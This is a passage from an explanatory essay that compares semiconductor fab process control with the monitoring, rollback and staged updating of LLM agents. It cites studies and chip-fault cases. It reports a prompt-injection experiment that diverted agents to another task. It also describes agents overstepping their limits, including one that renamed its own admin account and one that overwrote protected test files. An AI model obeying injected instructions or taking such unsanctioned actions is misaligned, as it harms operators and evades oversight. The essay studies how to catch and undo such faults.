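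A restart also abandons the work. It makes sense if

chance that a new run succeeds with the remaining budget > chance that the current run succeeds.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated these chances by running agents again from different points. Restarting failing runs at the right step would have raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered it by seven percentage points, because some of those runs would have succeeded without a restart. Reaching 57% requires never restarting a run that would have succeeded, so a real monitor would probably raise success by less.

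Restarting an agent only after it visibly fails may capture much of the benefit of correcting it while it works. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), agents had up to 60 model calls for each of four hard tasks. One long attempt succeeded 5% of the time, and two attempts of 30 calls succeeded 9% of the time. Restarting only after a visible failure also gave 9%, so stopping attempts that were still running added nothing. Most of the long attempts ended because the agent repeatedly produced invalid tool calls, which a harness can detect without judging the agent's progress.

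An agent can also use what it learned from its last attempt when it tries again. *AgentRewind* (2026) compared continuing after a failed check, restarting with notes from earlier attempts, and returning to an earlier point in the run. Continuing stopped helping sooner than the other two methods. Returning to an earlier point worked best, especially on long tasks, though some actions cannot be undone.

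### The missing target

The main objection to treating any of this as process control is that an agent has no single numeric target and no known gain. An instruction such as "improve the documentation" has no equivalent to a controller's target of 560 angstroms, because accuracy, clarity and completeness all matter, and improving one may harm another. A judge's score could serve as the target, but the corrections would then push the agent towards whatever the judge scores highly. The gain is unknown because a developer can't tell in advance how much a reminder will change the result.

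The objection is much weaker for narrow properties. Chen's tests in *Governance Decay* included a $100 spending limit and an approved region for deploying software. A program could check both from the agent's tool calls, without a judge. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly measured whether agents stayed within their permitted scope. Agents never exceeded that scope when the summary kept the limits, but they did in 87% of tests when the summary omitted them.

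Most of these properties are limits rather than targets. If an agent tries to spend $150, the harness can refuse and doesn't need to steer the agent back gradually. The pace of spending is more like film thickness, which has a target. Suppose an agent has $50 for ten similar parts of a job and has spent $28 after four, instead of the planned $20. The harness can cap each of the remaining six parts at $22/6, or about $3.67. The effect on spending is predictable because the harness enforces the cap, though the agent may do worse work with less money.

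For properties that depend on the model's behaviour, a developer can estimate the gain from trials. In Leins and colleagues' scheduled conditions, the students' scores fell between ratings by an average of 4.8 points without a reminder and 0.6 points with one. The difference of about four points probably overestimates the effect of a reminder, because the intervals without reminders included the steep early decline. A developer would also need to estimate the gain again for each model.

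Another option is to learn the correction. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate agent, by trial and error, to detect goal drift and write the correction. This avoids a fixed gain, but the training still needs some measure of success. The paper also notes that goal drift is harder to correct than a repeated error because each step can look reasonable by itself.

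The objection therefore still holds for an agent's overall goal, because an agent can stay within its budget and permitted folders and write the wrong report.

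## Holding, tracing and undoing affected work

Correcting an agent changes what it does next but does not undo its earlier emails, edits and payments. A chip factory has the same problem when it repairs a machine, because the wafers the machine processed before the repair may still be bad.

### From the alarm to the restart

The fab first stops the machine and holds the lots it has processed. Software can begin this without waiting for a person. SAP's *Implement FDC process control & reduce yield loss excursions and improve CPK* describes a system that can respond to an alarm by holding a lot or a single wafer. yieldWerx's *What Is Lot On Hold?* explains that a held lot can't move to its next step until somebody reviews the problem.

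Engineers then follow an out-of-control action plan, a written list of checks and responses for that alarm, so that every shift responds in the same way. If a film measures too thick, for example, they might measure the wafer again, then check the metrology tool against a reference wafer, and only then look at the recipe and the polishing pad.

Next the fab works out how far back the fault goes, starting from the last good measurement, since everything the machine processed after it is suspect. If lot 40 measured well and lot 45 measured badly, the fab holds lots 41 to 45 and any lots the machine processed while lot 45 waited for its result. If the shift is small, the fab should look further back, because one good reading is weak evidence that the shift hadn't already started.

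Sometimes a much later inspection finds a problem and nobody knows which machine caused it. Engineers then look for a machine that all the bad lots went through, but some machines will match by coincidence. Suppose a route has 600 steps, and at each step a lot goes at random to one of five chambers. That makes 3,000 combinations of step and chamber, and the probability that n bad lots all share a given one is 0.2^n. On average, three bad lots would share 24 combinations by chance, and six would share 0.19.

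Price and Sutherland note in their article on automotive fabs that extra inspection points narrow the search. If inspections show that the fault arose within a stretch of 30 steps, only 150 combinations remain, and three bad lots would share about one of them by chance. Connecting related alarms also helps. The patent *System and method for corrective action tracking in semiconductor processing* describes grouping alarms with common symptoms into one issue record and naming a person responsible for fixing the cause.

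Chips must also be traceable after they leave the fab. According to Texas Instruments' *Testing and Inspection of QML Class Q Ceramic Devices*, the date code on one of these military-grade chips can be used to trace its assembly lot and wafer lot.

The fab then decides what to do with the held lots, which is called disposition. Price and Sutherland describe automotive fabs that inspect every wafer in the affected lots, then release them, scrap them or downgrade them to non-automotive uses. Some lots can be reworked. A fab can strip off badly patterned photoresist and pattern the wafer again, but once it has etched the film through a bad pattern, it usually can't put the film back. Measuring the pattern before the etch is therefore more useful than measuring it afterwards.

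Finally, engineers requalify the machine with test wafers before it processes more product.

### Who decides that a machine is ready

People disagree about when to release a machine because they are responsible for different results. *Available Is Not In Control* (Shteinberg, 2026) describes a deposition chamber that stops at 2 a.m. and comes back online 40 minutes later. The operator wants to use it immediately because a later step is running out of wafers, while the process leader wants to run test wafers first. The dashboard shows the chamber as available, but it may still process wafers incorrectly.

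Suppose there is a 5% chance that the chamber is still faulty, and that it would ruin 200 wafers before anyone noticed. Releasing it untested would then ruin 10 wafers on average. If the test delays production by fewer than 10 wafers, the fab should test first. But a supervisor with an output target would see the extra production from skipping the test that night, while the damage might appear days later in somebody else's figures.

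This is a good reason to give the final say on a hold to process or quality engineers who don't have to meet the shift's output target. Shteinberg puts more emphasis on deciding together, since the operator, supervisor and engineer each know something the others don't. The two approaches are compatible if everyone contributes but the person who signs the release has no output target.

The manager of a late project has a similar incentive to restart a faulty agent. The agent shouldn't be able to release its own hold either, but it's useful to let it ask for one. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent can request a return to an earlier state by giving a reason, and the request can't directly change the environment. An agent that wrongly believes it is doing well won't ask, so an outside monitor must also be able to stop it.

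### Limiting changes

Fabs also try to avoid excursions by restricting changes to the process. The best-known example is Intel's Copy Exactly, introduced around 1991 for moving a new process from its development fab to its factories. WikiChip's *Copy Exactly! (CE!)* quotes the rule that Intel copies "everything which might affect the process, or how it is run". Intel makes exceptions for changes that are physically unavoidable or bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. Suppliers can't modify an approved part, and Intel audits the locked process every year.

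Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, modelled why a factory might refuse even a real improvement. A factory gains knowledge by working on its current process, but each change makes some of that knowledge obsolete:

growth in knowledge = a × learning effort − b × rate of process change.

Here a is how easily the factory learns, and b is how much each change disrupts its existing knowledge. In this model, delaying changes can be worthwhile even if they cost nothing to make. Freezing the process works best when the factory starts with little knowledge, learning is difficult, demand grows quickly and the product will sell for only a short time.

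Intel's results fit the model. Yields fell when it moved an earlier process to volume production, but not when it moved a later one under Copy Exactly. This is weak evidence, because the two processes differed in other ways and the Intel Foundation partly funded the research. The policy's drawback is that it delays changes, which most competitors chose to make sooner. Terwiesch and Xu quote an equipment vendor's marketing director who said Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business".

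Agents are easy to copy, since a developer can run the same model and harness a thousand times. They are harder to freeze because a provider may update or withdraw the model, and websites and databases change whatever the developer does. The disruption, b, may also be large. For example, Dubey's monitor wrongly flagged most healthy runs when the model changed.

Suppliers' changes also affect chip buyers, so the industry has a standard for announcing them. The current edition is JEDEC's *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (2025). Under Texas Instruments' *Product change notification (PCN)*, customers learn the reason for a major change, its expected effects on quality and reliability, the qualification plan or results, and when they can get samples.

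Notice periods and approval rules vary. Altera promises at least 90 days' notice in its *Quality Policies*. NXP's *Change Management and Customer Communication* treats 30 days without a reply as acceptance, while Texas Instruments won't change a custom device until the customer approves, according to its *Quality policies & procedures FAQs*. Even a new site for assembling and testing existing processors can require a notice. On April 29, Intel's *Product Change Notification* (2025) announced such a site in Vietnam and told customers to be ready by June 30.

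A model provider could similarly publish its test results and offer early access to a new version. Operators could then run their own reference tasks before switching.

### Checkpoints and records of changes

An agent's nearest equivalent to rework is returning to a checkpoint, a saved state from which work can continue. *AgentRewind* saves the agent's context and files before every model decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes notes on what went wrong. The harness then restores the saved state and adds the notes. The researchers tested this with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks.

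| What the harness restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent continued) | 62.2% |
| Context, with notes, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files, with notes, but not context | 65.9% |
| Context and files, without notes | 51.2% |
| Context and files, with notes | 87.8% |

Restoring the context without the files was worse than restoring neither, probably because the agent's record of its files no longer matched the actual files. In the benchmark, the agent also learned which requirement it had failed, and most ordinary work provides no such feedback.

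In one task, an agent had to repair a software library without changing six deliberately broken test files, but a wrong setting led it to overwrite them. When the agent continued from there, it created new broken files that didn't match the originals. Restarting recovered the originals but discarded the finished repairs. Going back to just before the mistake recovered the originals and kept the repairs.

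Rollback helps less when the error is in the plan. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace the faults in 95 failed runs. According to Claude's analysis, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. This analysis was based on the logs, and the researchers didn't rerun the agents or have people check the annotations.

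Agents' own attempts at recovery were no better. In 34 runs, the agent or its harness responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never completely removed the faulty information or belief. Requalifying an agent therefore has to include checking that the cause has been fixed, as well as running reference tasks.

Rolling back an agent's context and files doesn't undo its effects on other systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague for information over a chat system. It renamed its own administrator account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Rolling back the agent's context and files would not have changed the account name back.

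To undo such a change, the operator needs a record made when the change happened. *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it surveyed, and says that undoing external effects such as payments is even rarer. If an agent changes a price from $40 to $45, the log must include the old price. If it makes a payment, the log must include the transaction number so that somebody can request a refund.

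The rollback must also leave the log intact. If an agent makes a payment after a checkpoint and then returns to that checkpoint, its context no longer contains the payment, so it may pay again. Many services detect repeated requests by comparing an identifying key, but an agent may word its second request differently, so a key based on the original text might not match. The harness can prevent duplicates by checking the log before it allows another payment.

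### Walking back through an agent's steps

A fab looks back to its last good measurement, but an agent's log may not contain one. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) instead have a small language model inspect the log backwards, one step at a time. The model starts from the step where a separate detector estimates that drift began.

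The model first decides whether the step served the task. If not, it lists every change the agent made in that step, finds the documentation for the applications involved, and judges which changes are reversible. It then moves to the previous step. It stops after a set number of consecutive steps that served the task, because one good step could be a brief return to the task between bad ones. If the model has found no changes, the harness rolls the agent back to just before the earliest bad step. Otherwise, the harness sends a report to a person.

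El Hamraoui and colleagues tested the method on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications such as email and payments. They caused drift by inserting a malicious instruction that led the agent to do a different task. The instruction disappeared after the rollback in some tests but remained in others, for example in an email the agent would read again. When it remained, the recovery model also had to warn the agent about it.

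| Agent and instruction | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Recovery by small trained model | Recovery by the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instruction gone | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, instruction remains | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, instruction remains | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

Without special training, the small model, Granite 3.3 2B, recovered none of the tasks in the first test. With training, it recovered most of GPT-4o's lost performance, though five percentage points is only two tasks out of 40. GPT-4o mini benefited less because it often failed to use the warning.

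These tests covered only drift in which the agent changed nothing, the easiest kind to undo. The model's judgements of whether changes were reversible improved little with training, from 0.72 to 0.78 on an AI judge's scale of 0 to 1. The method can't undo changes, and it depends on the detector to identify the step it starts from. The published procedure checks only that step and earlier ones, so it would miss any later changes. A safer version would start from the agent's latest step.

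### How much a fault can cost

The interval between checkpoints limits how much work an operator has to repeat, but not how much permanent damage the agent does. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint every c tool calls, and a fault goes unnoticed for L calls. In the worst case, the fault starts just before the next checkpoint, so the harness has to go back past almost c good calls as well as the L faulty ones:

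maximum calls to repeat = c + L.

If a share p of calls is irreversible, an average of p × L faulty actions will remain in effect. A restored agent may also repeat irreversible actions it had already done correctly, up to about p × c on average.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides a realistic value for p. It sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and nearly half were for software engineering. An agent that writes to customers all day would have a much higher p. The table assumes that a fault goes unnoticed for 200 calls.

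| Checkpoint interval | Irreversible share | Maximum calls to repeat | Average faulty actions left | Good actions at risk of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 calls | 0.8% | 250 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 500 calls | 0.8% | 700 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 50 calls | 10% | 250 | 20 | 5 |
| 500 calls | 10% | 700 | 20 | 50 |

More frequent checkpoints preserve more work but don't reduce the number of faulty actions left behind. Checkpoints also take time. If they are c calls apart, each takes as long as s calls, and a fault starts once every M calls on average, then the time lost per call, measured in calls, is s/c + c/(2M). This is lowest when c = √(2sM), which is about 45 calls for s = 1 and M = 1,000.

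The harness also has to keep old checkpoints, because any saved after the fault began will contain it. In the Who&When runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median distance from a fault's origin to its visible effect was two-thirds of the run, so an operator should keep checkpoints from the whole run.

The last two columns are averages, so they don't limit the worst case, in which all 200 faulty calls are emails. A cap does limit it, because an agent that needs a review after every five irreversible actions can take at most five faulty ones between reviews. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a person approving every one of them would see only about eight requests in a 1,000-call run.

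An operator can also hold emails as a fab holds lots. If the harness keeps each email in an outbox for 150 calls and an alarm comes after 200 faulty calls, the operator can still cancel every email from the last 150 calls. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and all of those are emails, an average of 0.4 faulty emails would go out instead of 1.6.

### When every copy has the same fault

If ten chambers share a step equally and one fails, about a tenth of the lots are at risk, but a bad model or prompt update can affect every copy of an agent at once.

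Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of being faulty on a given day. If the faults are independent, about 10 agents will be faulty each day, and rarely more than 16. If the faults all come from updates that every agent shares, all 1,000 agents will be faulty on about one day in 100, and none on the other days. Both cases average 10 faulty agents a day, but a company that can check and repair the work of 20 agents a day could keep up only if the faults are independent.

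Shared faults also make it less useful for agents to check each other. Two independent agents that each fail 1% of the time will both fail on 0.01% of tasks. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both agents will fail on at least 0.1% of tasks.

In fabs, too, a single fault can affect many machines. At TSMC in 2019, a bad chemical reached many machines, and the company had to scrap wafers. Copy Exactly increases this risk because it copies any flaw in the process to every factory, but it also lets engineers use what they learn at one factory in all the others.

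Staggered updates reduce the damage from a faulty version by giving it to some agents first. Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 runs a day and people can review 100. If the company knows its normal success rate is 58%, reliably detecting a fall of four percentage points takes about 1,200 reviews, or 12 days. Updating every agent at once would expose 120,000 runs to the fault in that time and cause about 4,800 extra failures. Updating 5% of the agents first, and reviewing only their work, would expose 6,000 runs and cause about 240 extra failures.

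The benefit is large because reviews are scarce. If software could score every run immediately, a full update would produce 1,200 results in under three hours. Staggering would then mainly limit the damage while people responded to the alarm.

The company can also keep some agents on the old version, so that it can compare the two versions on live work as well as on reference tasks. The live comparison needs more data, about 2,400 reviews of each version, which takes 48 days in this example. The company can also return to the old version if its supplier still offers it.

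The separation has to include memory and files, because an old version that reads notes or unfinished work from a faulty new one may inherit its mistakes, as the trading agents did. A small trial can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one run in 10,000 has only an 11% chance of appearing among 1,200 reviewed runs, so reviewers may not see it until every agent has the update.

Waiting has a downside when the update fixes a problem. If it closes a security hole, a 12-day trial leaves 95% of the agents vulnerable while it runs.

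## Faults that escaped chip factories' controls

Chip factories use all of these controls and still make expensive mistakes. A few cost so much that the companies had to explain them to investors, which left a public record of what went wrong. The companies wrote most of that record and had reasons to play down the damage, but their financial filings give firmer figures than the early press reports.

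### TSMC's contaminated photoresist

In January 2019, TSMC found that a batch of photoresist had contaminated wafers at its Fab 14B factory. TSMC (2019) explained that abnormal treatment of one component had created a foreign polymer in the photoresist. The polymer damaged wafers made with 12- and 16-nanometre processes.

TSMC noticed the photoresist problem only when the wafers' yield departed from normal, and by then many more wafers may have gone through the same step. The company did not say how many wafers were affected or when it started using the batch of photoresist. *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* (Shilov, 2019) mentions media estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 wafers, which TSMC never confirmed. If the factory had coated 1,000 wafers a day from that batch, this would be 10 to 30 days of production.

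Tests of incoming chemicals or inspection of wafers during production might have stopped the fault sooner, and TSMC promised to tighten both. Shilov (2019) reported in *TSMC Chip Yields Hit By Bad Chemical Batch* that the photoresist deviated from its specification, so in principle a test on delivery could have caught it. But the test would have had to be sensitive to that polymer. A viscosity check, for example, would pass a contaminated batch with normal viscosity, no matter how many bottles the factory tested.

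A fab could instead try each new batch on a few wafers and compare the patterns with those from the old batch.

The widely quoted cost of US$550 million was revenue that TSMC expected to lose in the first quarter and recover in the second, after replacing the scrapped wafers. The company brought some production forward and saw extra demand, which together would add about US$230 million, so first-quarter revenue would fall by a net US$320 million. It expected gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) to be 2.6 percentage points lower in the first quarter, 1.5 points higher in the second and 0.2 points lower over the year.

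The loss itself was about a fifth of the US$550 million. In its 2019 annual report, TSMC recognised an estimated loss of NT$3.4 billion, or about US$111 million at the exchange rate implied by its 2018 report.

TSMC's first estimate of the damage was too low. According to 凌 (2019) of the Taiwanese news site cnyes, the company repeated ten days after the discovery that its quarterly revenue forecast would not change. It lowered the forecast on 15 February, 27 days after the discovery, when it had assessed all the affected wafers and decided to scrap more of them. Assessing the damage took far longer than stopping the use of the bad photoresist.

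### A virus from a new machine

Five months earlier, a computer virus had stopped machines across TSMC's Taiwanese factories. According to its 2018 annual report, TSMC had bought a new machine that contained malicious software, and its staff made a mistake when installing it. The virus spread once they connected the machine to the company's network, and the firewalls failed to contain it. ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* (2018) links the outbreak to WannaCry, a virus that had disrupted companies worldwide the year before and could spread without human help. According to Fortune (2018), no virus had shut down a TSMC facility before.

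The virus outbreak was noticeable without a control chart. It began on the evening of 3 August, and TSMC had about 80% of the affected machines working again by 2 p.m. on 5 August and the rest by the following day (TSMC, 2018). The company still lost NT$2.596 billion (US$85 million), about three-quarters as much as it later lost to the photoresist. Here too, the early headline figure was higher. ITPro reported a possible cost of $255 million, roughly the 3% of quarterly revenue that TSMC expected the virus to affect. TSMC expected to recover the delayed shipments in the next quarter.

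Fast detection did less to limit the loss because the virus spread from machine to machine. The usual calculation of material at risk assumes that a faulty machine exposes product at a constant rate, so halving the response time halves the exposure from that delay. Suppose the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes. One infected machine leads to 64 after an hour and 4,096 after two hours, if the network has that many. Responding in one hour instead of two would prevent 98% of the infections. A false note in a memory shared by many agents could spread similarly if agents that read it repeated it in new notes.

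The virus was also a fault in the control system, since it infected computers that help run the factory as well as the machines. Monitoring software on an infected computer can't be relied on to raise an alarm. Here the machines visibly malfunctioned, and TSMC reported shipment delays and extra costs but no corrupted data. Malicious software that quietly altered a few recipes might have done more damage, because the machines would have kept running.

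TSMC's remedies included an automated system that prevents staff from installing an unprotected machine. This is a stronger control than a written instruction to scan new equipment, because it still works when somebody forgets to scan. The company also strengthened its firewalls to stop viruses spreading between machines and factories. If a network had 20 isolated sections of equal size, a virus that entered one could reach at most 5% of the machines.

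### Contamination at two memory plants

In early 2022, contamination disrupted two Japanese plants, at Yokkaichi and Kitakami, that make flash memory for Kioxia and Western Digital. Kioxia's *Notice Regarding Production Status of Yokkaichi Plant and Kitakami Plant* (2022) gives late January as the suspected date, while Western Digital's later accounts give February. Both companies blamed a contaminated manufacturing material, but their announcements did not name the material or explain how the companies found the problem, so it is unclear how long the plants used it before anyone noticed.

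Jim Handy, an analyst quoted in Space Daily's *Contamination disrupts flash chip output at two Japan plants*, inferred that a supplier had shipped bad chemicals because the problem affected both plants. The inference is reasonable. Suppose each plant has a serious contamination of its own once every five years, and a shared source contaminates both once every 20 years. In any given week, the chance of two separate contaminations is (1/260)², or about one in 67,600. The chance of a shared one is about one in 1,040, or 65 times higher.

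That calculation favours a shared cause, which could be a supplier or the plants storing or preparing the material in the same faulty way. Kioxia did not expect the contamination to affect shipments of its older, two-dimensional memory, so the material may have been used only for three-dimensional memory. Engineers with the full production records could test these explanations by checking which batches of material each affected wafer had received.

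If a supplier was responsible, the inspection of incoming materials should have caught the fault, as it should have at TSMC. Having two plants in different parts of Japan gave little protection because both depended on the same material.

Here too, the first estimate rose, but only slightly. On 9 February, Western Digital (2022) expected to lose at least 6.5 exabytes (6.5 billion gigabytes) of flash memory. Three weeks later, Western Digital (2022) put the loss at about 7 exabytes. The plants had returned to normal operation in late February, but Kioxia warned in its *Notice Regarding Production Status Update of Yokkaichi Plant and Kitakami Plant* (2022) that shipments would still be affected while the plants built up to full production.

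Western Digital's *Form 8-K* (2022) lists $207 million of contamination charges for the financial year, equal to about 6% of its gross profit from flash memory before those charges. The charges covered scrapped product, rework, cleaning the plants, and fixed costs that continued while output was low. The total cost to both companies was probably higher, because this figure excludes Kioxia, whose notices give no cost.

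A factory that throws away a bad chemical must still clean out the residue the chemical left in pipes and chambers. Similarly, correcting a false entry in a database does not correct the copies that an agent has saved in its notes.

### Intel's 2011 chipset

A chip can also leave the factory in working order and fail later. On 31 January 2011, Intel announced a fault in its 6 Series chipset, a support chip that connects the processor to other parts of a computer. Some of the chipset's SATA ports, which connect hard disks and DVD drives, could degrade over time. Intel had already shipped some of the chips in the previous quarter, and computers containing the chip had been shipping for 22 days.

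In an interview for *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* (Shimpi, 2011), Intel vice-president Steve Smith traced the fault to one transistor in the circuit that supplied a timing signal to four of the six ports. Intel had set the transistor's voltage too high, so current leaked through its very thin insulating layer, and the leakage could grow over the years until the ports failed. The transistor was left over from an earlier design and served no purpose in this one.

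The error was in the design, so this fault could have occurred even if every machine in the factory had been exactly on target. A new chip would have passed a test of whether its ports worked, but measuring that transistor's leakage might have revealed the problem. According to PC Perspective (2011), Intel's engineers found the error obvious once they knew where it was. They fixed it by changing a metal layer to cut off the transistor's voltage.

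Intel discovered the fault by running chips at high temperature and voltage, which makes them age faster. A common model for the effect of temperature is

acceleration = e^[ (E/k) × (1/T(use) − 1/T(test)) ].

E is the energy needed to set off the ageing process, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T is temperature in kelvin. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that normally runs at 55°C ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C, so three years of continuous use would take about 14 days to simulate. These values are illustrative rather than Intel's own. A higher voltage would speed up the ageing further.

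Shimpi reports at least a 5% chance that some of the affected ports would fail within three years. At that rate, a test of 59 chips would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Testing that many chips before launch looks feasible, but the test would have had to use the B stepping, the revision that introduced the error and the only one that reached customers. Earlier revisions could have passed the same test. An agent's developer faces the same risk when making a small update after the last full round of tests.

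Intel estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $700 million. It also expected first-quarter revenue to fall by $300 million, but did not expect a material effect on full-year revenue, so a combined figure of $1 billion would overstate the loss.

Shimpi calculated that $700 million came to $87.50 for each of the about 8 million chipsets shipped, nearly the price of a whole motherboard. The chip was soldered to the board, so replacing it meant repairing or replacing something much more expensive. A 5% failure rate would mean 400,000 failed chipsets, but nobody could tell in advance which ones would fail. Some customers didn't need a replacement, because their laptops used only the two unaffected ports.

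### Oxidised connections in Intel processors

More than a decade later, in late 2022, Intel found a manufacturing fault in some of its early 13th-generation Core desktop processors (Intel, 2024). Vias, the tiny vertical connections between a chip's layers of wiring, had oxidised. In early 2023 Intel improved the process and added tests to remove suspect chips. By early 2024 it had confirmed that no affected processors remained in its supply chain, though some may still have been on shop shelves.

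Intel therefore fixed the process within a few months of finding the fault, but needed about another year to clear out the affected chips. The extra screens suggest that the existing ones had let some bad chips through. Intel's statement does not include the cost, the number of chips affected or how the fault was found, so this case is useful mainly for its timeline.

Another fault caused confusion about the oxidation. Many of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors were crashing. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* attributes what Intel calls the "Vmin Shift Instability" to a timing circuit that aged under high voltage and temperature. Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel recommended, and Intel's own microcode, the low-level software that helps control the processor, requested voltages that were too high. Intel corrected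 the microcode in several updates, starting in June 2024, but these couldn't repair oxidised vias.

Intel changed its account of how the faults were related. The FPS Review quotes an early statement that oxidation was "not related to the instability issue". Notebookcheck quotes the revised version, which linked oxidation to "only a small number of instability reports".

Engineers can't easily separate two faults that cause the same symptom by counting complaints. Suppose a company receives 1,000 crash reports a month and 30 of them come from oxidation. If customers report crashes independently, the monthly total has a standard deviation of about 32, so the drop of 30 from fixing the oxidation would not stand out in a single month. Engineers would do better to compare processors made before and after the manufacturing fix, or to examine the failed chips.

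### Why the faults escaped

The missed controls in this table are partly inferred from what the companies changed afterwards.

| Case | Missed control | How the company found it | Known duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC photoresist, 2019 | Tests of incoming material, inspection during production | Abnormal yield | Start of exposure not given | NT$3.4 billion (about US$111 million) |
| TSMC virus, 2018 | Checks at installation, firewalls | Machines malfunctioned | About three days to full recovery | US$85 million |
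| Kioxia and Western Digital, 2022 | Probably tests of incoming material | Not given | About a month until normal operation | US$207 million for Western Digital alone |
| Intel chipset, 2011 | Design review, ageing tests before launch | Tests at high temperature and voltage | Computers shipping for 22 days | US$700 million (estimate) |
| Intel vias, 2022 | Screening before sale | Not given | Over a year from discovery to clearance | Not given |

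The chipset was the most expensive case with a published cost, even though Intel found the fault within weeks of the computers going on sale. By then the chips were inside other companies' products. An agent's mistake can also become harder to fix once other people build on its work. An error in a price list, for example, may be much easier to fix in a draft than after publication.

These faults escaped for four reasons, and some cases involved more than one.

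**Unmeasured variable.** TSMC's routine checks did not reveal the polymer before it affected yield. Adding a measurement after a fault escapes detection protects against the same fault next time. But a fab can't measure every property of every chemical, so it also needs to test the overall result, such as the pattern a new batch produces. Agents' logs don't record everything either.

**Trusted input.** The photoresist and TSMC's new machine came from outside, as the contaminated material in Japan probably did, and the factories used all three without finding the fault. Suppliers' change notices help only when the supplier knows that something has changed, so they don't catch mistakes the supplier hasn't noticed. Agents are more exposed than factories, since many of the websites and databases they use have no agreement with the agent's operator and publish no change notices.

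The Intel chips had a latent defect: they could work when new and fail later, so checking more of them for normal operation in the factory would not have been enough. Ageing tests work because heat speeds up a physical process that would happen anyway, and engineers can estimate by how much. Developers can give an agent longer or harder tasks than it will normally face, but they have no comparable formula for converting 1,000 difficult tests into months of ordinary work, so they need to keep testing after release.

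Some faults occur in the control system itself. The virus at TSMC reached computers the factory needed to operate, and Intel's microcode helped age the processors whose voltage it was supposed to manage. A monitor should therefore depend as little as possible on the system it watches. An agent's monitor should run on a different model, though both could still rely on the same faulty database.

### What the public record leaves out

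These cases can't tell us how often faults escape, because companies usually publicise only the expensive ones. Intel's statement on the oxidised vias says that it communicates publicly about a product issue when the risk to customers exceeds its own thresholds. In general,

published escapes = all escapes × share that the company publishes.

Suppose one fab has 100 escapes a year and publishes 1% of them, while another has 10 and publishes 10%. Both publish one a year on average, although the first has ten times as many escapes.

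The threshold for public disclosure can be high. TSMC expected the faulty photoresist to reduce its gross margin for the year by only 0.2 percentage points. A fault a tenth as costly would have reduced it by 0.02 points and could easily have gone unmentioned. Small excursions therefore leave almost no public record, even if together they cost more than the large ones.

Published cases also make controls look worse than they are. Suppose 100 contaminated batches reach a factory. Tests on delivery stop 95 of them, inspection during production stops four, and the last one ruins enough wafers to make the news. The published record would contain only the case in which both checks failed, although together they stopped 99% of the batches. Faults found early also tend to cost less, so they are less likely to be published, and the record exaggerates how often companies find faults late.

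News from 2026 shows how the biggest losses can draw attention away from other evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* puts the cost of the explosion at $600 million, but it was not a process fault that slipped past inspection. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, covers a report that Intel had fixed yields that varied between wafers on its new 18A process. This is weak evidence of an escape, since engineers can know about poor yields for months while they work on them. Neither event is documented well enough to add to the table as an escape.

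A factory could estimate its escape rate from complete internal records of the faults it stopped and those it later found had escaped, but the estimate would omit faults that nobody found. It could also insert known faults and count how many pass the checks. If 10 out of 100 inserted faults get through, the estimated escape rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%. A fab may have to sacrifice wafers to do this, whereas an agent's operator can cheaply insert faults into copies of past runs. But the result applies only to faults like the inserted ones, and the people choosing them may not think to include some kinds of fault, such as a polymer in the photoresist.

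## Faults that escaped AI developers' checks

AI developers have also published accounts of faults that got past their checks. Two of them cover a fault from the change that caused it to the fix. Anthropic described problems with its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026, and OpenAI described an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. In both cases the developer had changed the product, so neither case is evidence that an agent drifts when nobody changes it. Like the chipmakers, both companies had reasons to play down the damage.

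### Three changes to Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to the harness caused the decline that users had been reporting.

| Change | Start | Fix | Days live | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | People who kept the default |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
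| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Users of three Claude models |

The lower effort and the deletion bug overlapped for 12 days. The length limit came six days after Anthropic had fixed both.

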